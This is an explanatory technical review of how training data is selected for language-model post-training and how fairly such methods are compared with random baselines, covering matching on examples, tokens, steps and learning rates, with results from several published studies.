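# Random baselines and fair comparison in prompt and data selection research

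## How training data is selected and what "better than random" means

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large general corpus. In post-training, developers use far less data to teach it to follow instructions, answer in ways people prefer and solve problems correctly. Data selection for post-training means choosing the most useful prompts or examples from a larger collection. Researchers have proposed many scoring rules for making this choice. The natural way to test a rule is to compare a model trained on the data it selects with a random baseline, which is a model trained on a random subset of the same size from the same collection.

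Beating random selection is harder than it looks. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested four well-known selection rules on four instruction datasets and found that none consistently beat random draws across datasets, subset sizes and benchmarks. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that many methods did worse than random selection when choosing from millions of examples, though one fairly simple method still did better. How much such results matter depends on the stage of training, the purpose of the selection, and exactly what the selected subset has to beat.

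### The three stages at which selection happens

Open post-training recipes often run three stages in sequence. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) use a different kind of data for each stage: prompts with completions, then preferences, then rewards that a program can verify. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later model family from the same institute, the Allen Institute for AI. The family's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 2.27 million examples in the first stage, 200,000 preference pairs in the second and about 105,000 prompts in the third.

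The first stage is supervised instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT. Each training item is an instruction paired with a response. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to that response, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). It does this by reducing the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct next token. The response takes the most effort to produce. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote some of the responses in *LIMA* by hand and call the work laborious. Many developers have a stronger model write the responses instead, which replaces labour with computation. For some of its coding prompts, the Olmo 3 team generated up to 16 responses per prompt and ran test cases to remove the wrong ones.

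In preference tuning, the second stage, each item is a prompt with two responses and a label marking the better one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) divides the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model on preferences, and reinforcement learning. In the middle step, as *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes it, annotators pick one of two outputs, and the reward model learns the pattern in their choices so that it can rate new outputs automatically. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs.

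Labels are the main expense here. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a judgement by a capable AI model costs less than a cent. Labels also go out of date. Meta's team gathered new ones before each round of tuning because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on outputs unlike those it has seen. Some recipes avoid labelling altogether. For their reasoning models, the Olmo 3 developers took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, assuming that the more capable model's response was better.

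The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by Lambert and colleagues. Each training item is a prompt with a way to check the answer, such as a reference solution to a mathematics problem or a set of test cases for a program. The items don't include responses, so the model writes its own during training, and each one is called a rollout. In the simplest case, a correct rollout receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one receives 0. For Olmo 3, the model writes a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and the training signal for each is its reward minus the group's average.

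An RLVR prompt therefore takes little space to store but a lot of compute to use. Rollouts for the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The developers estimate that generating them took about five times as much compute as the training updates for the 32-billion-parameter model, and about 14 times as much for the smaller one.

### Pool, budget, criterion and target

All three stages use the same terms. The candidate pool is the full set of available prompts or examples. The selection budget is how many examples, tokens or labels the chosen subset may contain, and the selection criterion is the rule or score used to choose the items.

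Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, define the problem for instruction tuning as choosing, from a pool D and with a budget B, the subset S of exactly B examples such that a model trained only on S has the lowest expected loss on the target task. Trying every subset is impractical because even a pool of 100 examples has more than 17 trillion subsets of size 10, and each would need its own training run.

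Most methods score every item in the pool, then take the highest-scoring items until the budget runs out. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) describe this shortcut as a two-step greedy algorithm and list its assumptions: adding data never lowers performance and brings diminishing returns, and the sample questions used for scoring come from the same distribution as the test. Taken literally, the first assumption means a subset can't beat the whole pool, but many selection papers report as their main result that one does. Scoring items one at a time also ignores redundancy. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their own method gives two identical examples the same high score, although the second probably adds little.

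Targeted selection looks for data that resembles a small set of sample questions, called the query set, from a known task or set of tasks. The query set stands in for the test, which the method isn't allowed to use. LESS used 285 questions for a benchmark covering 57 school and professional subjects, and only nine, one per language, for a multilingual benchmark. Target-free selection, which Diddee and Ippolito call general-purpose, is meant to improve a model overall without targeting a particular task. It has no query set and therefore no agreed quantity to minimize, so what counts as "better" depends on which benchmarks are chosen afterwards.

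### Families of selection criteria

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sorts selection criteria by whether the scores come from a stronger outside model or from the computations of the model being trained, and by whether they measure the quality of single items or the variety of the whole subset.

The most direct criterion is a quality rating. A strong model grades each example, say from 0 to 5 for accuracy, and the developer keeps those with high grades. Selecting by length takes the least compute, since the developer just keeps the examples with the longest responses or the most tokens. A third criterion is perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is high for text that the model predicts poorly. Some methods take the examples with the highest perplexity, and others take the middle of the range.

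Perplexity has a flaw as a measure of how hard an instruction is to follow, since a response can be hard to predict for reasons that have nothing to do with the instruction. An answer full of rare names is one case. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, correct for this with a score they call instruction-following difficulty (IFD). For an instruction Q and an answer A it is the ratio of two losses:

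IFD(Q, A) = L(A | Q) / L(A)

The score is the model's average loss on the answer after reading the instruction, divided by its loss on the answer alone. A ratio near 0 means that the instruction makes the answer much easier to predict. A ratio close to 1 means that the instruction hardly helps, and the method keeps these examples, treating them as the ones the model can learn most from. A ratio above 1 means that the instruction makes the answer harder to predict. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the two do not belong together, so they discard the example. Before scoring, they train the model briefly on about 1,000 varied examples to teach it the basics of following instructions.

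Papers compute IFD in different ways, so two that both select by IFD may have trained on different data. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) gives it as a ratio of perplexities rather than a ratio of losses, which can change how examples rank. Suppose an instruction cuts the loss on one answer from 2.0 to 1.2 and on another from 0.5 to 0.25. The first example scores higher by the ratio of losses, 0.6 against 0.5. The second scores higher by the ratio of perplexities, 0.78 against 0.45, because that ratio depends on the difference between the losses.

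Two families of selection methods, embedding similarity and gradient influence, need a query set. Embedding similarity turns every example into a vector, using either a small text encoder or the internal states of a language model, and ranks pool items by how close their vectors are to those of the query questions. Gradient influence compares the directions in which different examples would move the model's parameters. If a training example and a query question would move them in similar directions, a training step on the example should, to a first approximation, lower the loss on the question. LESS is the best-known gradient influence method.

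Diversity criteria judge the set rather than the item. A typical one repeatedly adds whichever example lies farthest from everything already chosen.

For RLVR prompts, the usual criterion is the solve rate, the share of rollouts that the model gets right. The Olmo 3 developers had the 7-billion-parameter model attempt each prompt eight times before training and dropped prompts with a pass rate above 62.5% (six or more correct answers). They did this because training subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the differences are all zero, and the compute used on that prompt produces no training signal.

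### The benchmarks that recur

Five tests come up again and again in this literature:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, testing factual knowledge.
- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics word problems.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard): 23 difficult reasoning tasks taken from a larger collection.
- IFEval: about 500 prompts with explicit requirements, which a program can check in the response.
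- AlpacaEval: 805 open-ended instructions, on which a judge model compares two models' responses and reports a win rate, the share of comparisons in which it prefers one model's response to the other's.

Some of these benchmarks are now too easy for strong models. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 93.5% on GSM8K in 2024. Selection studies still use these benchmarks partly because they train small models, usually with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which have room to improve.

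### How small subsets became attractive

Much of the interest in small subsets goes back to two papers from 2023. In one of them, LIMA, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other models, and tended to prefer them to the answers of a same-sized model trained on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 machine-written examples. Zhou and colleagues argued that this was because a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and alignment mostly teaches it a style.

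LIMA's 1,000 training examples came from different writers and sources than Alpaca's. Comparing the two therefore cannot isolate the effect of a selection criterion, although LIMA is often cited as evidence for selection. A smaller experiment in the paper tests selection more directly. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored about half a point higher, on a six-point helpfulness scale, than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered examples from the same site.

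*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) selected training data from a fixed pool. It used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. Training time for a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 80 minutes to 14. GPT-4 judged the model trained on this subset to be better than the one trained on all the examples. Human raters comparing 13-billion-parameter models also leaned toward the one trained on the subset, which had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses over 160 prompts.

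Beating the full dataset does not establish that the ratings found the good examples. Training on fewer examples for the same number of epochs (passes through the data) also means fewer updates to the model, and the settings may suit a shorter run. A random subset of the same size would share those advantages. Chen and colleagues ran the needed control by training a model on 9,000 random examples. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.87 with the full data and 25.88 with the random subset, so dropping more than four-fifths of the data at random did not lower the score. The filtered subset scored 26.03. On MMLU, the filtered subset scored 38.78 and the random subset 36.93, but the full data scored higher than both, at 40.86.

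### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"This selection method works" can mean that the selected subset beats the full data, that it beats a random subset of equal size, or that it beats random selection at equal total cost. Diddee and Ippolito note that papers very commonly report the comparison with the full data. This comparison helps a developer judge whether they can safely throw away most of a pool, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the selection criterion.

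The results for LESS show that beating the full data and beating random selection are different claims. Xia and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. With Mistral-7B on BBH, training on the full data gave a score of 53.0, a random 5% gave 54.5 and the LESS subset gave 56.0. The LESS subset beat the full data by three points, but the random subset achieved half of that gain. With Llama-2-7B on MMLU, the full data gave 51.6, LESS 50.2 and random 46.5. The selection criterion clearly helped here, since LESS beat random by nearly four points, but a developer who wanted the best model should have used all the data.

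Comparing a selected subset with a random subset of equal size tests the selection criterion itself. This requires a training-matched comparison, which gives each method the same amount of training data and leaves out the compute, money or time spent computing the criterion over the pool. The result can also depend on whether the random subset is a plain draw or one balanced across source datasets.

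Beating random selection is usually harder when the methods are matched on total compute, including scoring and training, than when they are matched on dataset size. Random selection takes almost no compute, so the baseline can be trained on more data with the compute the other method uses for scoring. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that renting the compute to score the Alpaca dataset by IFD costs about $111, compared with $15.60 to train on all of it. The extra data does not always help the baseline, as Mistral-7B's scores on BBH show, so a method could in principle beat random selection more easily at equal compute than at equal size.

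The training stage determines which of the two comparisons with random matters more. If human preference labels cost several dollars each, a few cents of computation to decide which pairs to label adds little to the total, so equal numbers of labels come close to equal cost. In RLVR, the selection criterion can use up the same resource it is meant to save. Measuring a solve rate over eight attempts means generating eight rollouts for every prompt in the pool, including the prompts that the filter then discards.

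## What the random baseline is and what it must match

Two researchers can both train on "a random subset of the same size" and end up with quite different baselines, because they may draw the subset differently or train on it under different conditions. Either difference can change the baseline's score by several points, as much as many selection methods gain.

### Ways to draw a random subset

The simplest random baseline is a uniform draw, which gives every example in the pool the same chance of selection, so each source dataset appears roughly in proportion to its size. *DeGMatch* (2026), a paper on selecting reasoning examples, takes its random subsets from one fixed random ordering of the pool. With such an ordering, a larger subset can extend a smaller one, so a change in score between two subset sizes does not come from drawing an entirely new subset.

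A uniform draw can be a weak baseline when one source dominates the pool. Ivison and colleagues built a pool of 5.8 million examples from twelve sources, with 4.1 million of the examples coming from Open Orca. Together with two FLAN collections, which recast older language-processing datasets as instructions, Open Orca made up 94% of the pool. A uniform draw of 326,000 examples therefore contains about 230,000 from Open Orca and only about 1,100 from Code Alpaca, a set of programming exercises.

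Source-balanced random takes equal numbers from each source. When a source runs out, Ivison and colleagues divide the rest of its quota equally among the others. By their counts, a balanced draw of 326,000 takes all 20,022 Code Alpaca examples and about 45,800 from each of the six largest sources. Open Orca's share falls from 71% to 14%. With Llama-2-7B, the two kinds of draw gave these scores:

| Benchmark | Uniform random | Source-balanced random |
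|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2 | 51.5 |
| GSM8K | 18.0 | 21.8 |
| BBH | 44.5 | 45.1 |
| TyDiQA (multilingual questions) | 55.3 | 50.7 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 25.7 | 32.2 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 81.5 | 87.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.9 | 43.2 |
| Average | 44.5 | 47.5 |

Balancing the random sample across sources added three points without scoring any examples. That is enough to change whether a method beats random selection. One embedding method in the study averaged 45.3, which is above the uniform random baseline but below the source-balanced one. The best method beat the uniform baseline by 6.4 points and the source-balanced baseline by 3.4.

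Balancing does not always help. In a second pool, where synthetic mathematics problems made up more than half of 4.8 million examples, uniform random averaged 74.6 and source-balanced random 74.7. Uniform random scored higher on GSM8K (81.2 against 76.0) but lower on programming (76.4 against 87.2). Source-balanced random also requires someone to decide what counts as a source. Splitting FLAN into two sources, for instance, doubles its quota. But this decision takes almost no effort, so if a method beats only uniform random, its scores have not yet been shown to be worth computing.

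A stratified draw first groups similar examples, usually by k-means clustering of their embeddings, and then draws at random within each cluster. If each cluster's quota is proportional to its size, the average composition is the same as in a uniform draw, and stratifying only reduces the random variation between draws. That variation is already small when many examples are drawn. A cluster with 1% of the pool supplies about 100 of 10,000 uniformly drawn examples, give or take 10. Equal quotas would change the composition much more, as source balancing does.

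In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia and colleagues tried to improve selection methods by clustering the data and taking the highest-scoring examples within each cluster instead of across the whole pool. When they selected for high loss, clustering raised the average score of Llama-3-8B from 47.6 to 52.5. Their five uniform random draws averaged 53.0, so clustering had mostly undone the harm done by selecting for high loss.

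Diddee and Ippolito added a variant called strict random, which draws only from examples that none of the tested methods placed in its top 10,000. Strict random did worse than everything else in most of their evaluations, which suggests that the methods favour useful examples to some extent. However, it is a poor model of chance, because a uniform draw would include some of the excluded examples. A method can easily beat strict random but only tie with uniform random. Averaging the two baselines, as Diddee and Ippolito did for IFEval, therefore probably makes random selection look worse than it is. Strict random also needs a large pool. Their Dolly dataset has about 15,000 examples, so excluding even one method's top 10,000 leaves only about 5,000 to draw from.

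They also slightly altered their ordinary random baseline, redrawing any subset that shared more than 30% of its examples with a method's selection. This probably made little difference, because two independent subsets of 10,000 from Alpaca's 52,000 examples share about 19% of their examples on average, and that overlap varies very little between draws.

The random draw must also start from the right pool. Many methods filter first and then rank, and a baseline drawn after the filter tests only the ranking. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied offline RLVR in *GIST*, which trains on a fixed stock of responses instead of generating new ones during training. They generated 32 responses per prompt and kept 1,593 prompts that had enough of both correct and incorrect responses. Their method and their random baseline then each chose four correct and four incorrect responses per prompt. This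 comparison isolates the choice of responses well, but it doesn't measure any benefit from filtering the prompts, because both sides use the filtered set.

Some methods select individual tokens instead of whole examples, and their random baseline should also select tokens. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) compares its method with randomly chosen tokens that make up the same proportion of the text. It also tests random unbroken stretches of the response, since scattered tokens might do badly simply because they are scattered.

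### Untrained, full-data and longest-response controls

A random baseline shows whether one subset is better than another, but not whether training helped. For that, a study needs the zero-shot score, which is the model's score before any fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues report one for each of their models. On their six measures, Qwen2-7B averaged 52.9 before training, 58.1 after training on 10,000 random examples from OpenHermes (the mean of five draws), and 59.7 after training on the full million. One percent of the data, chosen at random, therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement. A selection method would need to beat random selection by only 1.6 points here to match training on the full data.

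The zero-shot score can also show whether a method that beats random selection improves the model. Llama-3-8B scored 65.3 on MMLU before training, and fine-tuning on OpenHermes lowered this score whichever subset Xia and colleagues used. The five random subsets gave scores from 62.7 to 63.8, and the subset chosen by LESS gave 64.2. LESS beat random selection here by lowering the score less, so a developer who cared only about MMLU should not have trained on this data.

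A full-data control shows what the smaller budget costs, provided that the full-data run has suitable training settings.

The longest-response control tests whether an elaborate criterion mostly measures length. An elaborate score that only matches this control has little practical value. Diddee and Ippolito rank examples by response length, while *DeGMatch* counts every token in the training sequence. A criterion can favour either long or short text. Xia and colleagues found that selecting for high loss favoured long responses, whereas IFD chose very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens on OpenHermes. A longest-response control would help to explain the first result but not the second, which needs a control that picks short examples.

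### Equal examples, unequal tokens

Most studies set the selection budget as a number of examples, but examples vary greatly in length. In the two datasets that Xia and colleagues used, examples average 354 tokens in OpenHermes and 1,142 in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. At these averages, 10,000 examples contain 3.54 million tokens in OpenHermes and 11.42 million in WildChat, so the WildChat subset provides 3.2 times as much training text and takes roughly 3.2 times as much compute. A budget of 3.54 million tokens would cover only about 3,100 WildChat examples.

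The same gap can occur within a single pool if a criterion favours long examples. Its size depends on where the training code cuts off long sequences. Xia and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per example, and Diddee and Ippolito allowed 512 in their main runs. With the lower limit, the model never trains on most of a very long response, so selecting the longest responses adds fewer tokens than it would if they were used in full.

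It also matters which tokens are counted. The model processes the whole example, but instruction tuning often computes the loss only on the response, whose tokens are then called supervised tokens. In the FLAN data used by Yin and Rush, the average prompt has 356 tokens and the average response 31. In their Open Assistant data, a set of conversations written by people, the averages are 35 and 213. Responses therefore make up about 8% of the tokens in FLAN and about 86% in Open Assistant. Yin and Rush set their budgets as shares of all tokens, which suits a study of compute because compute depends on everything the model processes. A study of how much the model learns from each response should match supervised tokens as well.

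Unequal token counts can also favour the random baseline. GIST and its random baseline used the same number of responses, but GIST computed the loss on only some of the tokens in each. At the checkpoint Huang and colleagues chose for each run, the random baseline had trained on 6.64 million supervised tokens and GIST on 4.55 million. GIST still scored higher on GSM8K, 45.8% against 43.1%, so extra supervision cannot explain its lead.

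*TRIM* (2026) compares three ways of selecting data from Alpaca and Dolly under the same cap of 800,000 tokens. The first draws at random. The second starts by removing near-duplicates with MinHash, a fast way to estimate how much two texts overlap. The third removes near-duplicates and then uses embeddings to select for variety. When a 1.1-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on each subset, perplexity on held-out text differed by less than 0.2%, with random selection slightly ahead.

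This is a small experiment with an undemanding measure, and it did not test quality ratings or difficulty scores. Its result is still plausible for the two filters it tested. At about 200 tokens per example, the cap allows roughly 4,000 of the pool's 67,000 examples. If an example has one near-copy in the pool, a random draw that includes the example has only about a 6% chance of including the copy too. The subset therefore contains few duplicates, and removing them can't help much.

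### Equal epochs, unequal steps

An optimizer step is one update of the model's parameters, computed from one batch of examples. The number of steps in a run is

steps = epochs × examples / batch size

Xia and colleagues trained for three epochs with a batch size of 128, which gives about 234 steps for 10,000 examples and about 23,400 for 1,000,000. The full-data model therefore has a hundred times more data and a hundred times more updates, and either could explain a difference in score. Matching the steps would require 300 epochs on the small subset, and the model would probably start to memorize it. A better solution is to choose the number of epochs separately for each run, using held-out data.

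Two subsets with the same number of examples automatically get the same number of steps, but subsets matched on tokens may not. A random subset with examples of OpenHermes length needs about 32,300 examples to match the 11.42 million tokens in 10,000 examples of WildChat length. At a batch size of 128, three epochs then take about 756 steps instead of 234. Raising the batch size to about 413 would make the step counts equal, but the best learning rate often changes with the batch size. No single comparison can match everything, so it helps to report examples, tokens and steps for each run and to say which the study held equal.

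### Learning rate and tuning effort

The learning rate determines how far each step moves the parameters. Researchers often choose a rate that works well for their method and use the same one for the random baseline. This looks fair because the setting is identical, but it gives the method an advantage. Let s_M(η) be the method's score at learning rate η, and s_R(η) the score of the random baseline. Let η_M and η_R be the rates that suit each of them best. The gap that the researchers report is then

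s_M(η_M) − s_R(η_M) = [s_M(η_M) − s_R(η_R)] + [s_R(η_R) − s_R(η_M)]

The first bracket is the gap between the method and the baseline when each runs at its own best rate. The second is the drop in the baseline's score when it runs at the method's rate instead, which cannot be negative. If random selection scores 50 at its own best rate but 48 at the method's, a method that scores 51 appears to lead by three points when its real lead is one.

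In *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control*, Zhu (2026) measured how much the learning rate can matter. The experiments used on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and learns to match a larger model's predictions for each token. Zhu compared training on all tokens with training on a random 5% and on the 5% where the two models disagreed most. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the untrained small model.

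| Tokens used for training | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.00005 | Rate 0.000025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | +1.9 | +3.6 | +3.3 |
| Random 5% | −3.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| 5% with most disagreement | −8.2 | −1.5 | −3.2 |

Training on all tokens beat training on the selected tokens by 10.1 points at the highest learning rate and by 5.1 points at the next highest. The random subset also appeared sensitive to the rate, trailing full training by 5.5 points at the highest rate and 1.6 at the next, but with three runs per setting this change was not statistically significant. Zhu also found that rescaling the learning rate would not make the comparison fair, because the optimizer's updates were almost the same size relative to the rate in every condition. The effect did not appear on a harder mathematics test in the same setup, and selecting tokens differs from selecting whole examples. Even so, most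 selection studies would be easier to trust if they followed Zhu's recommendation to report every method at every learning rate.

The main comparative studies did little tuning of the learning rate. Yin and Rush used a rate of 0.00002 for models of up to 13 billion parameters and doubled it when the budget was 2.5% or 5% of the tokens, so that the shorter runs would converge. They doubled it for every method, including random selection, so the change did not favour any method by design, but the rate was not tuned for each method either. They list sensitivity to such settings as a limitation. Ivison and colleagues also used one rate for all methods at each model size.

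Diddee and Ippolito tried three combinations of learning rate and decay schedule, and kept the one that came closest to the MMLU scores in the original selection papers. If this choice introduced a bias, it probably favoured the selection methods, which makes the random baseline's strong results more convincing. They did not tune the full-data run for each dataset, which they acknowledge may explain some of the cases where a small subset beat it. Their comparisons with random subsets are therefore more reliable than their comparisons with the full data.

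Tuning the baseline first is a stricter approach. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) chooses its learning rate by training on random subsets, with ten runs and a fresh subset each time, and then uses that rate for every method. In the equation above, this removes the baseline's handicap, and any handicap falls on the method instead. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which studies how to choose problems for reinforcement learning, checks the baseline afterwards. It reports results at six learning rates for uniform random sampling and for the strongest competing method. The rate from the main experiments was best or tied for best for both, and no other rate lifted either above about 35% accuracy, well below the new method. The check used one task and one random seed, but it makes an untuned baseline an unlikely explanation for the gain.

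Selection methods also have their own settings, such as a similarity threshold or which text to embed. A researcher who tries several variants and reports the best gives the method extra chances that random selection does not get. Ivison and colleagues tested five variants of their embedding method and adopted the best. In the same setup, the variants averaged between 43.2 and 46.4, and source-balanced random selection averaged 42.2. Even the weakest variant scored higher than random selection, so the extra attempts may have widened the lead but did not create it.

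### A closely matched control

In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) matched their random baselines more thoroughly than most researchers do. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on demonstrations of using tools to zoom in on images or run code, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They selected demonstrations by the average amount of reasoning before each tool call, keeping 320 of 2,000. These 320 contained about a quarter of the supervised tokens, so four epochs on them gave the model about as many supervised tokens as one epoch on all 2,000.

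The first baseline, Random25, has 320 demonstrations, like the selected subset, with the same number for each tool and the same number that use no tool. It also matches the subset's number of supervised tokens within each of these groups, and its training uses the same four epochs, 50 optimizer steps and reinforcement learning. Matching the token counts means the draw is not fully random. The 320 demonstrations are 16% of the pool, so an ordinary draw would contain only about 16% of the supervised tokens. To reach 25%, Random25 has to include longer demonstrations.

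After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the selected subset answered 69.8% of 6,431 test questions correctly, compared with 66.7% for the Random25 model and 66.2% for the model trained on all 2,000 demonstrations. Hu and colleagues then built a second baseline, Matched-Random25, which also roughly matches the selected subset's mix of source datasets, number of tool calls per demonstration and distribution of lengths. The model trained on it scored 68.4%. Matching these properties more closely cut the method's lead by more than half, from 3.1 points to 1.4, or about 87 questions. Matched-Random25 did slightly better than the method on one of the five benchmarks.

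The right baseline depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to use the method cares about the 3.1 points, because the better mix of examples is part of the benefit. A researcher who wants to know whether reasoning before tool calls is what matters should look at the 1.4 points. Matching can also go too far, because each additional constraint leaves fewer possible subsets. A baseline that matched the selected subset on every property behind its score would contain nearly the same examples.

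### When a criterion works by choosing longer responses

Length is the hardest property to handle this way. If a criterion beats random selection only because it picks longer responses, a baseline with equally long responses will erase its lead. Whether this removes a confound or the effect itself depends on why the length helped.

Longer responses may help only because they add training tokens. Length is then a confound, since a random subset with more examples would bring the same benefit. But a long response may also contain something that a short one leaves out, such as the steps of an argument. In that case length is part of what makes the example good, and matching the random baseline on length removes a real effect. The model may also learn to write longer answers, and the judge model may score long answers higher whatever they contain. That is a fault in the benchmark, and the scoring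 should correct for it. Diddee and Ippolito used AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate for this reason.

When the selected examples are longer than the random ones, a study can separate the effect of extra training from that of better examples by matching total tokens but not length. The random baseline then contains more examples, but shorter ones. If the selected subset still wins, its long examples are worth more per token. If its lead disappears, the additional tokens were probably responsible. Matching both the number of examples and the number of tokens cannot separate the two effects, because it also makes the average lengths equal.

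Xia and colleagues tried selecting directly by length within k-means clusters. On OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B averaged 56.2 with this method and 53.0 with random selection, while Qwen2-7B showed almost no difference (58.2 against 58.1). The study did not hold total tokens equal, so Llama's gain could have come from better examples or from training on more tokens.

In the PRIOR experiments, both random baselines had about as many supervised tokens per demonstration as the selected subset, and both scored lower. Hu and colleagues also selected the demonstrations with the most total reasoning, rather than the most per tool call, and got 65.2%, below Random25. Overall length therefore does not explain why their criterion worked.

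They also shortened the reasoning directly. Starting with a larger selected subset, they cut about half of the text before each tool call and left the questions, tool calls and final answers unchanged. They then doubled the number of epochs, so the model trained on about as many tokens of reasoning as before. Accuracy still fell from 67.9% to 65.9%, which suggests that the longer reasoning did more than add training tokens. However, the extra epochs also repeated the rest of each demonstration twice as often, which may have contributed to the drop.

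## Instruction tuning without a target task

In 2024, two research groups re-ran published selection methods with the same training set-up and compared each one with random subsets of the same size. Both found that the methods rarely beat random selection when there was no target task. Newer papers report beating random selection by up to eight points, so either the methods have improved or the comparisons differ.

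### Six methods on pools of up to a million examples

Most selection methods had been tested on pools of tens of thousands of examples from a single source. Xia and colleagues wanted to know whether the methods would still work at the scale of a real training run, noting that Qwen2 was fine-tuned on more than 500,000 examples. They used two pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with about a million mostly machine-written examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat, with just over 440,000 conversations.

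They selected 10,000 examples from each pool with each of six methods. They left out methods that need ratings from a stronger model, because rating a million examples would cost too much. Besides LESS and IFD, they tested a rule that takes the examples with the highest loss. SelectIT has the model rate each example and gives more weight to ratings that stay the same when the rating prompt changes. DiverseEvol adds the examples that lie farthest from those already chosen, and ZIP builds the subset that a compression program can shrink least.

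They then trained Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B on every subset and on five random draws from each pool. The table gives the average of six scores: BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU, and IFEval under strict and loose marking rules.

| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 43.2 | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| Random, mean of five | 58.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
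| Random, lowest to highest | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Highest loss | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Token length, within clusters | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| Whole pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

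Xia and colleagues write that most results fall within the range of the random draws, but only nine of their 24 averages do (six methods across the two pools and two models). Ten were below the lowest random draw, and five were above the highest. A method no better or worse than random would have a one-in-six chance of beating all five draws and the same chance of losing to all five, so chance alone would produce about four results on each side. The five wins are close to that number, but the ten losses are more than double it. LESS and IFD account for six of the losses. No win was more than 1.5 points above the random mean.

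The test was less fair to some methods than to others. LESS needs a query set, and Xia and colleagues gave it 1,000 random examples from each pool, so it selected data that resembled the pool in general. Its poor scores are weak evidence of how it performs with a real target. Xia and colleagues also simplified DiverseEvol, whose original procedure would have needed more than a terabyte of memory for OpenHermes.

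They repeated the experiment with 50,000 examples, and some of the rankings changed. With Llama3-8B on WildChat, ZIP had beaten every random draw at the smaller size, but it now scored 53.2, just below the lowest draw. (LESS, IFD and SelectIT have exactly the same scores on every benchmark at both sizes in this setting, which looks like a copying error.)

DiverseEvol has the best record in the study, but only with Qwen2-7B. With that model, it beat all five random draws on both pools at both sizes, scoring up to 2.5 points above their mean. With Llama3-8B on WildChat, it lost to all five at both sizes. Its lead with Qwen2-7B on 10,000 OpenHermes examples comes entirely from IFEval, which counts twice in the average.

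Selecting by token length within clusters worked better for Llama3-8B than any of the six methods. On WildChat, it beat the random mean by 2.2 points and the whole pool by almost one point, but Qwen2-7B gained nothing from it on that dataset. With 50,000 examples, Llama3-8B kept a lead of 1.3 points on WildChat, but on OpenHermes it scored 55.4, slightly below the best random draw at 55.6. Long examples may help partly by adding training text, which would explain the smaller gain, since extra text matters less once the subset is large.

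### First at 5,000 examples, last at 10,000

Diddee and Ippolito worked with smaller pools and varied the selection budget more. Their pools were Dolly (15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks), Alpaca (52,000), a reduced version of FLAN (88,000) and Evol (196,000 examples that ChatGPT made by rewriting simpler instructions). They selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from each, trained LLaMA-7B, and used three random seeds for the baseline.

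They tested AlpaGasus (which uses ChatGPT ratings), selecting the longest responses, IFD (which they call Cherry) and DEITA. DEITA ranks examples with a scoring model trained on ChatGPT's ratings, then selects from the top down, skipping any example too similar to one already selected.

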